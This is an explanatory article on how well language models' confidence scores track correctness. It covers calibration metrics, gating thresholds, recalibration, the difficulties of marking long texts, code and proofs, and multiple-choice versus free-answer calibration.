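# How well language models judge the correctness of their own long texts, code and multi-step reasoning

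## What does it mean for a model to estimate whether it is right?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over what could come next. The result can read well and still be wrong. Confidence estimation assigns an output a number, usually from 0 to 1, that serves as the probability that the output is correct. Methods for grading such numbers predate language models: Glenn Brier published one for weather forecasts in 1950, and machine-learning researchers later applied such methods to image and document classifiers. Most of the early evidence on language models comes from multiple-choice questions and short factual answers. Models now also write reports, programs and proofs, where a single number has to cover a great deal of text.

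In practice, a model's confidence score is useful for deciding which answers need human review. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, describe a system that acts on every answer scoring above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Without a score, the operator can only act on every answer, including the wrong ones, or have people check them all, which limits the work to what reviewers can handle. Where several models work in a chain, the system can also use the score to decide when to stop and ask the user. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. If only one model is less confident when it is wrong, its scores help users find the errors, but an accuracy table ranks the two models equally. They also read the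 public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every value p that the model uses. Calibration is a property of a set of outputs, so a single answer cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated.

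Discrimination is the ability to give correct outputs higher confidence than incorrect ones. Only the order matters, so a model can discriminate well even if all its confidence estimates are far too high.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose six out of ten answers are correct, so the base rate (the share of answers that are correct) is 0.6. Forecaster A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Forecaster B gives 0.95 to each of the six correct answers and 0.85 to each of the four wrong ones. A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find the errors. B separates right from wrong perfectly, but anyone who reads its scores as probabilities will expect about nine correct answers instead of six.

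Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the first property. It sorts outputs into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of outputs in bin m, N is the total number of outputs, accₘ is the share of the bin's outputs that are correct and confₘ is their mean confidence. All of A's answers are in one bin, where accuracy equals mean confidence, so its ECE is 0. For B, with bins a tenth wide, the sum is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37.

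The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If the bins are 0.2 wide, all ten of B's answers fall in one bin, with a mean confidence of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.6, and the ECE drops to 0.31 even though B's answers and confidences are the same. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, while an early study from the AI company Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. ECE figures from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

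AUROC measures discrimination. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but there is no need to draw the curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random, wager that the correct one has the higher confidence, and AUROC is how often the wager wins. Ties earn half credit, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies, which gives

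AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ · P(s⁺ = s⁻)

where s⁺ is the confidence of a random correct output and s⁻ that of a random incorrect one. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. B wins all 24 and scores 1.0. A ties on all 24 and scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one:

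Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A scores (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24, and B scores (6 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.85²) / 10, or about 0.29. B scores worse even though it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly and A only reports the base rate. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score equals a calibration penalty, minus a credit for separating right from wrong, plus a constant that depends only on the base rate (here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24). A has no penalty and no credit. B gets the largest possible credit, 0.24, but its penalty is 0.29.

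### Thresholds and coverage

A gate accepts outputs whose confidence is at or above some threshold. Coverage is the share of outputs it accepts, and should be compared with the accuracy of those outputs. With a threshold of 0.9, forecaster B has 60% coverage and 100% accuracy on the accepted answers. Forecaster A's confidence can't be used to trade coverage for accuracy, since any threshold accepts all ten answers or none.

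*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which starts with a target accuracy and a validation set of answers already marked right or wrong. It then finds the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers reach the target, and applies that threshold to new questions. Applying it to new questions matters because a threshold can fit chance features of the validation set. When Alves and Vermeersch set a threshold for 97% accuracy on one of their weaker predictors, accuracy was 94.2% on answers not used to choose the threshold, so the error rate was nearly twice what they intended.

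The target itself should come from costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work this out for a system that can either act or pass the decision to a person. Acting on an answer that has probability p of being right costs (1 − p) × (cost of an error) on average. Asking costs the person's time whatever the answer. The two are equal at

threshold = 1 − (cost of asking) / (cost of an error)

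so if an error costs four times as much as asking, the system should act only above 75%. This rule takes the confidence at face value, and here calibration starts to matter. Let asking cost 1 and an error cost 4. Forecaster A's answers all fall below 0.75, so all ten go to a person at a total cost of 10. Forecaster B's all lie above it, so the system releases all ten, four of them wrong, at a cost of 16. B has the better information and produces the worse outcome.

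Models differ widely in when they choose to pass a decision to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and told them how accurate a prediction in that situation would be. GPT-5-mini passed half its decisions to a person when the stated accuracy was 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%.

### Recalibration

B's fault is easy to repair. Platt scaling fits a curve with two parameters to past outcomes and uses it to translate old confidence p into new confidence q:

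q = σ(a · logit(p) + b), with logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit stretches probabilities out over the whole number line, and σ, its inverse, brings the result back between 0 and 1. Logistic regression on marked answers supplies a and b, and the language model stays as it was. With a = 10 and b = −23.4, B's 0.95 becomes 0.998 and its 0.85 becomes 0.002. The gate now releases the six correct answers and sends the four wrong ones to a person, at a cost of 4. (Ten answers make this look easier than it is; a real fit needs many more, and a separate set to test it on.)

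As long as a is positive, the curve always rises, so it keeps the answers in the same order and AUROC does not change. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling to the reported probabilities of seven models. Calibration error fell for all seven, for some by a factor of five to eleven, while AUROC moved by at most 0.003. Such a curve cannot help forecaster A separate right answers from wrong ones, because it maps every 0.6 to the same number.

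Researchers disagree about whether to report calibration or discrimination. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC, which measures discrimination, because raw scores are often informative but on the wrong scale. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment, where a user sees the number and has to know what it means. The choice depends largely on whether marked answers from the same kind of task are available. If they are, poor calibration is much easier to correct than poor discrimination. A user who sees only "90% sure" in a chat window has no such data and needs the number to be accurate without correction.

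### Where the confidence comes from

A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to strings, but these are not the probability that an answer is true. Researchers have to build a confidence score from the string probabilities or from something else. They commonly use four sources.

Token probability is the confidence estimate that takes the least computation. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact string, which shrinks as the string grows, so researchers usually take the geometric mean instead. The estimate's quality depends on which tokens are included. In Alves and Vermeersch's experiment, the AUROC was 0.80 when they averaged over the answer alone and 0.64 when they averaged over everything the model had written, including formatting. Some models don't make token probabilities available. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence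 for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, Google removed them from Gemini with version 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations.

Sampling agreement needs only the model's text output. The researcher asks the model the same question n times, and if the most common answer appears f times, the confidence is f/n. This takes n times as much compute as asking once, and with ten attempts the confidence can only move in steps of 0.1. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time still gets a confidence of 1.0.

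Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes when asked how sure it is. It works with any model, but it tends to be too high, cluster at round values and shift with the wording of the request. When Hsiao added a warning to the prompt that the model had been overconfident in the past, calibration error fell for all ten models tested, from 11.2% to 4.0% for GPT-4.1. The models were judging the factual faithfulness of texts they were given, which is related to judging their own texts but not the same task.

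A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and predicts whether the answer is correct. Running it adds almost no computation, but training it requires access to the model's weights and a set of answers already labeled as correct or incorrect.

Alves and Vermeersch compared three of these sources on 10,705 answers from Gemma 2, an open model with two billion parameters. Almost all the questions came from SQuAD, a dataset that pairs each question with a passage containing the answer. Of all the answers, 81% were correct.

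| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0% |

The stated confidence has the best ECE of the three but is useless for deciding which answers to accept. It took only eight distinct values, most of them close to the base rate, so it resembles forecaster A. The probe resembles B, except that its estimates were too low. Platt scaling cut the probe's ECE to 0.006 without changing its AUROC. The ranking of sources may not hold for larger models, since a model this small may just be poor at putting its uncertainty into words. Even the probe did worse on six sets of questions it wasn't trained on, where its coverage at 95% accuracy fell to 20.7%.

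Two further measures, both from Kadavath and colleagues, recur throughout the literature. One is P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when shown a proposed answer. The prompt repeats the question, adds the model's own answer under the label "Proposed Answer", and asks "Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False". It ends with "The proposed answer is:", and the probability that the next token is "(A)" is P(True). P(True) is therefore a token probability, but of a verdict on the answer rather than of the answer's wording.

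P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a model's estimate, made before it answers, of how likely it is to answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and trained the model, through an added output, to predict from the question alone what share would be correct. This definition counts lucky guesses as knowledge. In an example they credit to Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four by picking at random. How well either measure works depends heavily on the task and the kind of model.

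A base model is trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions. A reasoning model is trained to write out long working before its final answer. These differences affect what a confidence score measures. For example, once a reasoning model has reached 42 in its working, it may give the token "42" in its final answer a probability close to 1, whether or not the working was sound.

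### What a longer output changes

So far, each output has been judged right or wrong as a whole, but a longer output can be right in some parts and wrong in others. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, use the product of two matrices as an example. Marking the whole matrix wrong because of one bad entry ignores the correct entries. Marking each character separately gives −130 partial credit for the matching digits when the answer is 135. They mark each entry instead, but an essay has no such obvious unit.

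Calibrated confidence in each part of an answer is not enough to work out the probability that the whole is right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a two-step task in which both steps depend on the same toss of a fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 in each is calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 0.25 for the task. But the true probability is 0.5 if both steps need heads, and 0 if one needs heads and the other tails. The product is wrong in both cases because it assumes the steps are independent, and in a derivation or a program the later steps build on the earlier ones.

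Longer answers can also be worded correctly in more ways. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, as Lin and colleagues point out, yet a model splits its token probability between them, and a program counting identical strings would record a disagreement. Some tidying can fix this for one-word answers. But two correct essays on the same question may not share a sentence, nor two correct programs a line, so measuring agreement between samples first requires a way to decide when two attempts are equivalent.

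When the verdict can differ between parts of an output, discrimination can also be measured in two ways. Amit and colleagues distinguish an AUROC that pools the parts of all outputs from one that compares parts only within the same output. A score can have a high pooled AUROC just by being higher on easy prompts than on hard ones, without indicating which line in a particular answer is wrong.

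## What counts as correct in an essay, a program or a derivation?

Measures of calibration and discrimination both compare a model's confidence with a verdict of right or wrong. For a short factual answer, the verdict comes from an answer key. No key can list every correct essay, program or derivation, so researchers check an essay's claims against a reference source, run a program on tests, and have experts or another model read a derivation. All of these methods produce some wrong verdicts, which affect the ECE and AUROC.

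### Claims in a text

Most marking of long texts follows a procedure that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, designed for biographies. They had three systems write about 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into atomic claims (short statements with one piece of information each), and human annotators corrected the split. Other annotators looked up each claim in English Wikipedia and labeled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score of a response y is the share of its claims that the source supports:

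f(y) = (number of supported claims in y) / (number of claims in y)

A system's FActScore is the average share of supported claims per response, over the prompts it answers. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. Scoring whole sentences would have been too coarse, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

One generated sentence reports that the singer Ylona Garcia has appeared in various TV shows, and names three of them. It yields eight claims, paraphrased here:

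| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several television programs | Supported |
| Garcia was on *ASAP* | Supported |
| The name *ASAP* is short for "All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party" | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television program | Supported |
| Garcia was on *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* is a television program | Irrelevant |
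| Garcia was on *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television program | Irrelevant |

The sentence scores 4/8, or 50%. The two irrelevant claims have that label only because they elaborate on claims that Wikipedia doesn't support, but they still count in the denominator. Without them the score would be 67%. *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a Philippine TV series, so a model is right to give the last claim a confidence of 0.99. A study that treats every label except "supported" as an error would still count the model as overconfident.

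The formula gives all claims equal weight and assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim. That assumption mostly holds for biographies, where pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of labels. Some disagreements had no clear answer. For example, Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title, but its text says someone else invented the metal detector he was known for.

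In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues adapted the procedure to other subjects in SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. According to *HalluLens* (2025), it uses GPT-3.5 as the marking model and Google Search in place of a fixed source. Before checking a claim, SAFE rewrites it to replace vague references and drops it if it isn't relevant. SAFE also closes a loophole in FActScore, where a response with a single safe claim gets 100%. Its score, F1@K, combines precision P, the share of claims that are supported, with recall R = min(S/K, 1), where S is the number of supported claims and K is the number a complete answer should have:

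F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

With K = 30, a response with 15 supported claims out of 20 has P = 0.75 and R = 0.5, and scores 0.60. A response with five claims, all supported, scores 0.29. The choice of K therefore determines how long a good answer should be. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, set K to the median number of claims across all models' responses in a domain, and acknowledge that this penalizes short, accurate answers when other models write at length. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the marking model, counts only supported claims when taking the median.

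VeriScore's main change is to extract only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, skipping advice, opinions and fiction. It also reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace pronouns with names. Human raters preferred VeriScore's extracted claims to SAFE's 93% of the time.

These changes address faults in the older methods. FActScore's method extracted the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, but nobody can check that claim without knowing who "he" is. Splitting can also lose the connection between two facts. Song and colleagues cite a sentence claiming that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. A search might confirm the victory and the reputation without confirming that one led to the other. SAFE's method also extracted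 trivial claims, such as "3.2 is a number". These inflate the AUROC in a confidence study, because they are true and any model will be sure of them.

A harder problem is that "unsupported" rarely means "false". Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. VeriScore merges the last two groups, so 144 of these claims would count as errors, although the search results contradicted only nine. Some of the rest are surely true. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 claims that Wikipedia didn't support, all about little-known people, and found that three were correct. The choice of source also affects the "unsupported" label more than the "supported" one. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE and compared the results with the original. The correlation was 0.93 for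 the number of supported claims but 0.82 for the number of unsupported claims, which a confidence score is supposed to find.

Human marking cost about $4 per biography, so most studies use a language model instead. Min and colleagues report that their automatic version comes within 2% of the human result, but this is the error in a system's average score, where wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out. On ChatGPT's biographies, a marker built on Meta's LLaMA model came within 0.4 points of the human score, while one built on ChatGPT was off by 6.8 points. But the ChatGPT marker was better at identifying unsupported claims, with an F1 of 80 against 71. A confidence study needs correct labels for individual claims, so the ChatGPT marker would have been the better choice here.

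### Programs and their tests

A specification defines what a program should do for every input, but tests check only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass. One task in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems from 2021, is to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a program that sorted the elements and then converted them to a set and back, which can scramble the order. The program passed when the answer was [2, 3] because the elements happened to stay in order, but it returns [8, 1, 6] when the answer should be [1, 6, 8].

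Jiawei Liu and colleagues (2023) used this example in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* and built HumanEval+, which has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval. MBPP+ similarly adds tests to MBPP, another set of short Python problems. When a program passes the original tests but fails the new ones, the choice of tests affects whether a model's confidence in that program looks accurate. A confidence of 0.2 in the sorting program looks too low on HumanEval but appropriate on HumanEval+.

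Tests can also fail correct programs. The best-studied case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a description of a reported issue, and has to fix the issue without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that a change must pass both the tests that check whether it solves the issue and those that check whether it breaks unrelated code. The tests come from the project's own fix, so they can depend on details that another good fix wouldn't share. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", notes that a conceptually correct rewrite may fail because it renames a method.

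Three developers reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these problems, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for one problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function named `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description didn't ask for. One problem from the algebra library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.

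The 59.4% applies only to problems chosen because a strong model struggled with them, but it means that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (16%) are flawed, which is above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. OpenAI considers these problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve as described. Yet by September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results, probably in part because models were trained on the original fixes. On one of the flawed problems, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a parameter required by the tests but not by the description might have been added in a later version of the software. If a model is confident because it has memorized the fix, its calibration on this benchmark is a poor predictor of its calibration on new code.

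A change that deserves to pass its tests may still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, applied this stricter standard in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It paid maintainers of three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The maintainers would not have merged many of the changes that passed the tests. They also reviewed the original human fixes, which gives a baseline for their strictness.

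The maintainer's standard is closer to what users of coding models want, but it depends on taste and each project's conventions, so the labels are less repeatable than test results. It also changes what a model's confidence refers to. If a model gives its code a 90% chance of passing the tests and is right 90% of the time, it will still be overconfident if a researcher reads that number as the chance of a merge.

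### Steps in a derivation

The easiest way to mark a derivation is to compare its final answer with the known one, but bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer also passes. For example, someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Proofs can't be marked this way, because the statement to prove is already in the question. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions from their collection because a model can guess the answers.

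Marking the first error requires reading the steps. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, count a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what comes before. Suppose a coat costs $80, a shop takes off 25% and the customer then pays 10% tax. A model writes:

1. The discount is 25% of $80, which is $20.
2. The reduced price is $80 − $20 = $50.
3. The tax is 10% of $50, which is $5.
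4. The total is $55.

Step 2 is the first error, because the reduced price is $60. Step 3 could be labeled either way. It follows from step 2 and its arithmetic is right, but the tax is really $6. Marking it correct would endorse a false statement, while marking it wrong would penalize the model twice for one mistake. Jia and colleagues avoid this choice by labeling the derivation up to each step instead of the step itself. A derivation that contains an error still contains it after more steps, so the first label here is "correct" and the other three are "wrong". The first "wrong" label therefore marks the first error. The rule needs adjusting for models that go back and fix their mistakes, as reasoning models often do.

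Having people label steps is expensive, so some researchers estimate the labels. They let a model continue from each step many times and record how often it reaches the right final answer. Jia and colleagues object that this measures what happens after the step rather than whether the step is correct. A model that can recover from a mistake would make the mistaken step look correct.

For proofs, even an accurate first-error label can be misleading. If a proof has a notation slip on its second line and a false lemma on its ninth, the label marks only the slip. Kong and colleagues therefore have experts with PhD-level training read the whole chain and separate fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, which need only a small correction or some added justification. The experts record every recoverable error and the first fatal one. A proof whose only fault is the notation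 slip would be wrong under the first-error rule but can be valid under this one, so the share of proofs counted as correct depends on the rule. Under this rule, someone also has to decide how large a gap in an argument must be to count as fatal.

### How wrong labels distort the measures

Suppose first that the marking errors are random, in the sense that they have nothing to do with the confidence score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive the effect on AUROC. Let u be the share of outputs marked correct that really are correct, and v the share of outputs marked wrong that really are wrong. Their formula simplifies to

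measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) · (u + v − 1)

If both shares are 0.9, a perfect score of 1.0 appears as 0.90 and a score of 0.70 appears as 0.66. Amit and colleagues get the same figure of 0.90 for a perfect score when a tenth of the labels are wrong and half the outputs are correct. This kind of noise moves every method's score toward 0.5, and it moves the best scores the most. If u + v is greater than 1, the methods stay in the same order on average, although a small test set may still put two close methods in the wrong order. Amit and colleagues show that when the errors fall in the worst possible places, a 10% error rate in balanced data can move the AUROC by up to 0.2, whatever the original score.

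The effect on ECE is easy to work out for a single bin. If a marker reverses a random share ε of its verdicts, a true accuracy of a appears as

measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

If a marker mislabels 10% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones (ε = 0.1), outputs that are right 90% of the time appear to be right 82% of the time. A calibrated model, which reports 90% confidence in them, then looks 8 points overconfident, and an underconfident model that reports 82% looks calibrated. At low confidence the effect reverses, and outputs that are right 10% of the time appear to be right 18% of the time. A marker whose only errors are rejecting true claims, as tends to happen when a search has gaps in its coverage, makes a calibrated model look overconfident at every confidence level. Recalibrating on the same labels, for example with Platt scaling, doesn't help because it fits the model's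 confidence to the marker's errors.

Marking errors that are related to the confidence score are worse, because they can change which method ranks first. Many studies have marked answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, and have counted a score of at least 0.5 as correct. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" has a precision of 1/6, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.29, so it counts as wrong. The probability of the whole string shrinks with length, so a confidence score based on it will also be low for the longer answer and will appear to have detected an error, even though the answer is right.

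Santilli and colleagues compared eight confidence methods under seven ways of marking answers, using four models and four sets of questions. The ranking of the methods changed with the way of marking. Answer length, used as a confidence score, was competitive under markers based on shared wording or similarity but came last when a language model did the marking. The language-model markers also agreed best with human verdicts, which were collected for 450 answers, four for each. The models tested had about seven billion parameters and answered in single sentences, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is for essays. The mechanism doesn't depend on answers being short, though, and marking can also favour long responses, as F1@K does.

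Santilli and colleagues recommend marking with a language model, but warn against using the same model to mark answers and to produce the confidence estimates. In an example from FActScore, several model-based markers accepted the false claim that the architect Samuel Oboh, whom Wikipedia describes as Canadian, is Nigerian. They apparently did so because of his name, and one accepted the claim even with passages from Wikipedia in its prompt. A model that wrote the claim because of the same association would probably be confident in it too, and a study using such a marker would record the false claim as a confident, correct answer.

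Mistakes in marking can also affect a model's confidence estimates through training. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) use VeriScore's verdicts to correct the confidences in their training examples, with targets above 0.8 for supported claims, around 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. The middle target limits the damage from failed searches, but the model still learns to be less sure of true claims that the search can't confirm. Amit and colleagues avoid marking mistakes altogether in their SALT benchmark by using only tasks, such as matrix multiplication, for which a program can compute the entire correct output in advance.

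## Why are models better calibrated on multiple-choice questions than on free answers?

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues tested four Anthropic base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, on questions in several formats. The largest model was well calibrated when it chose between lettered options, but its confidence was less reliable when it judged answers it had written itself. Newer models show a similar gap. The gap comes partly from how companies train their models and partly from how researchers measure confidence and choose questions.

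### Anthropic's experiments of 2022

When a multiple-choice prompt labeled the options with letters, the model's confidence in an option was the probability it gave that letter as the next token. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large mixed collection. It was well calibrated even on LogiQA, whose logic questions are hard for language models. Calibration improved with model size and with examples in the prompt. It was worse when the prompt listed the options without letters and the model had to write out its choice in full.

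Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse, because even the largest model gave the new option too little probability. Putting 20 examples in the prompt did not help. On an ordinary multiple-choice question, a model only has to pick the best option, but to pick "none of the above" it has to decide whether any of the others is good enough. Judging a free answer requires the same kind of decision.

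The model was able to make such decisions in a simpler setting. It was given either the correct option or a randomly chosen wrong one, and had to judge whether that option was true or false. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on this task, except for some overconfidence when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. But a randomly chosen wrong option may be easy to reject.

The models had more difficulty judging their own answers. Kadavath and colleagues had them answer trivia questions (TriviaQA), arithmetic problems and missing-word questions (Lambada), and write solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and HumanEval programming problems. Without examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model gave that its answer was correct, was often close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated, although it tended to be higher for correct answers. Calibration became reasonable with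 20 examples. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so they mainly adjusted the probabilities rather than making them better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

Models have trouble judging their own free answers, possibly because they find their own wrong answers plausible. Models of every size could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that chat models are also more confident in an answer labeled as their own than in the same answer labeled as the user's.

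P(True) improved when the prompt also showed five answers the model had sampled for the same question. The gain was clear on all the short-answer tasks and smaller on GSM8K and HumanEval. This is likely because five short answers make it obvious which one the model gives most often, while five programs may all look different and still do the same thing.

P(IK), the probability a model assigns before answering that its answer will be correct, also worked less well outside short-answer questions. The table gives AUROCs for the 52-billion-parameter model after two kinds of training. The broader training set contained the first four tasks in the table but not GSM8K.

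| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A model trained only on trivia could therefore predict to some extent which Python functions it would get right, but training on examples of the task helped a lot. The gain on GSM8K is more interesting because neither training set included it. Calibration transferred less well than discrimination. On Lambada, the trivia-trained model's estimates were far too low for almost every question, and on GSM8K the model went from underconfident to overconfident with the broader training.

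P(IK) also changed with the information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer. Hints for solving a GSM8K problem raised P(IK) too, but wrong hints raised it less than good ones, and hints for a different problem lowered it.

Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data to check whether these results meant only that the model had learned which questions are hard for everyone. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on trivia questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on those that only B answered correctly. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model's estimates contained some information about itself, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

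### One letter or many wordings

When the options are lettered, the whole answer is a single token. *I-CALM* (2026) notes that in a free answer, the uncertainty is spread over a sequence of tokens. The same answer can also be worded in many ways. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.40, "It's Paris" with 0.25, "The capital of France is Paris" with 0.15 and "Lyon" with 0.20. It answers Paris 80% of the time, but no single string has a probability above 0.40. A researcher who uses the string's probability as the model's confidence will find the model badly underconfident.

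The prompt affects how many wordings of an answer are likely. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took five small instruction-tuned models' answers to four question sets and changed only the text before each answer. After the bare question, the answers' average token probability was 0.149, and it was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. After a prompt that asked for a best guess and its probability, the average was 0.732, and it was too high in all 20.

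The second prompt also changed how token probability ranked the answers, raising the average AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, better than token probability under the first prompt but worse than under the second. Most of the change between prompts came from the instruction to give only a short guess. The second prompt also had an unfair advantage, because the models had written the answers under it. Still, whether free answers appear underconfident or overconfident by token probability may depend largely on the prompt.

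### Why pretraining might calibrate free answers

The obvious remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings that mean the same thing. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, do this and offer a theory of when the result should be calibrated. A function B sorts every possible answer z to a question x into classes with the same meaning. The probability of class k is

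π(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all z with B(z) = k

The model's confidence is the probability of its largest class, and its answer is correct if that class matches the reference answer. In practice, researchers estimate π by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning, so the estimated confidence is sampling agreement, the share of samples that fall in the largest group.

The argument starts from the training objective. Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for each text is −ln of the probability that the model gave to it. Suppose that on questions where the largest class has probability 0.7, it is correct only 60% of the time. The model could multiply the probability of every string in that class by 6/7 and of every other string by 4/3, which would lower its confidence to 0.6. Its average loss on these questions would change by

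−0.6 · ln(6/7) − 0.4 · ln(4/3) ≈ −0.023

So the miscalibrated model has a higher loss than necessary. Nakkiran and colleagues prove in general that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

The next step is to assume that a base model has already made any improvement that is easy for it to learn, because pretraining lowers the loss for a long time. Earlier theoretical work proves a weaker version of this assumption.

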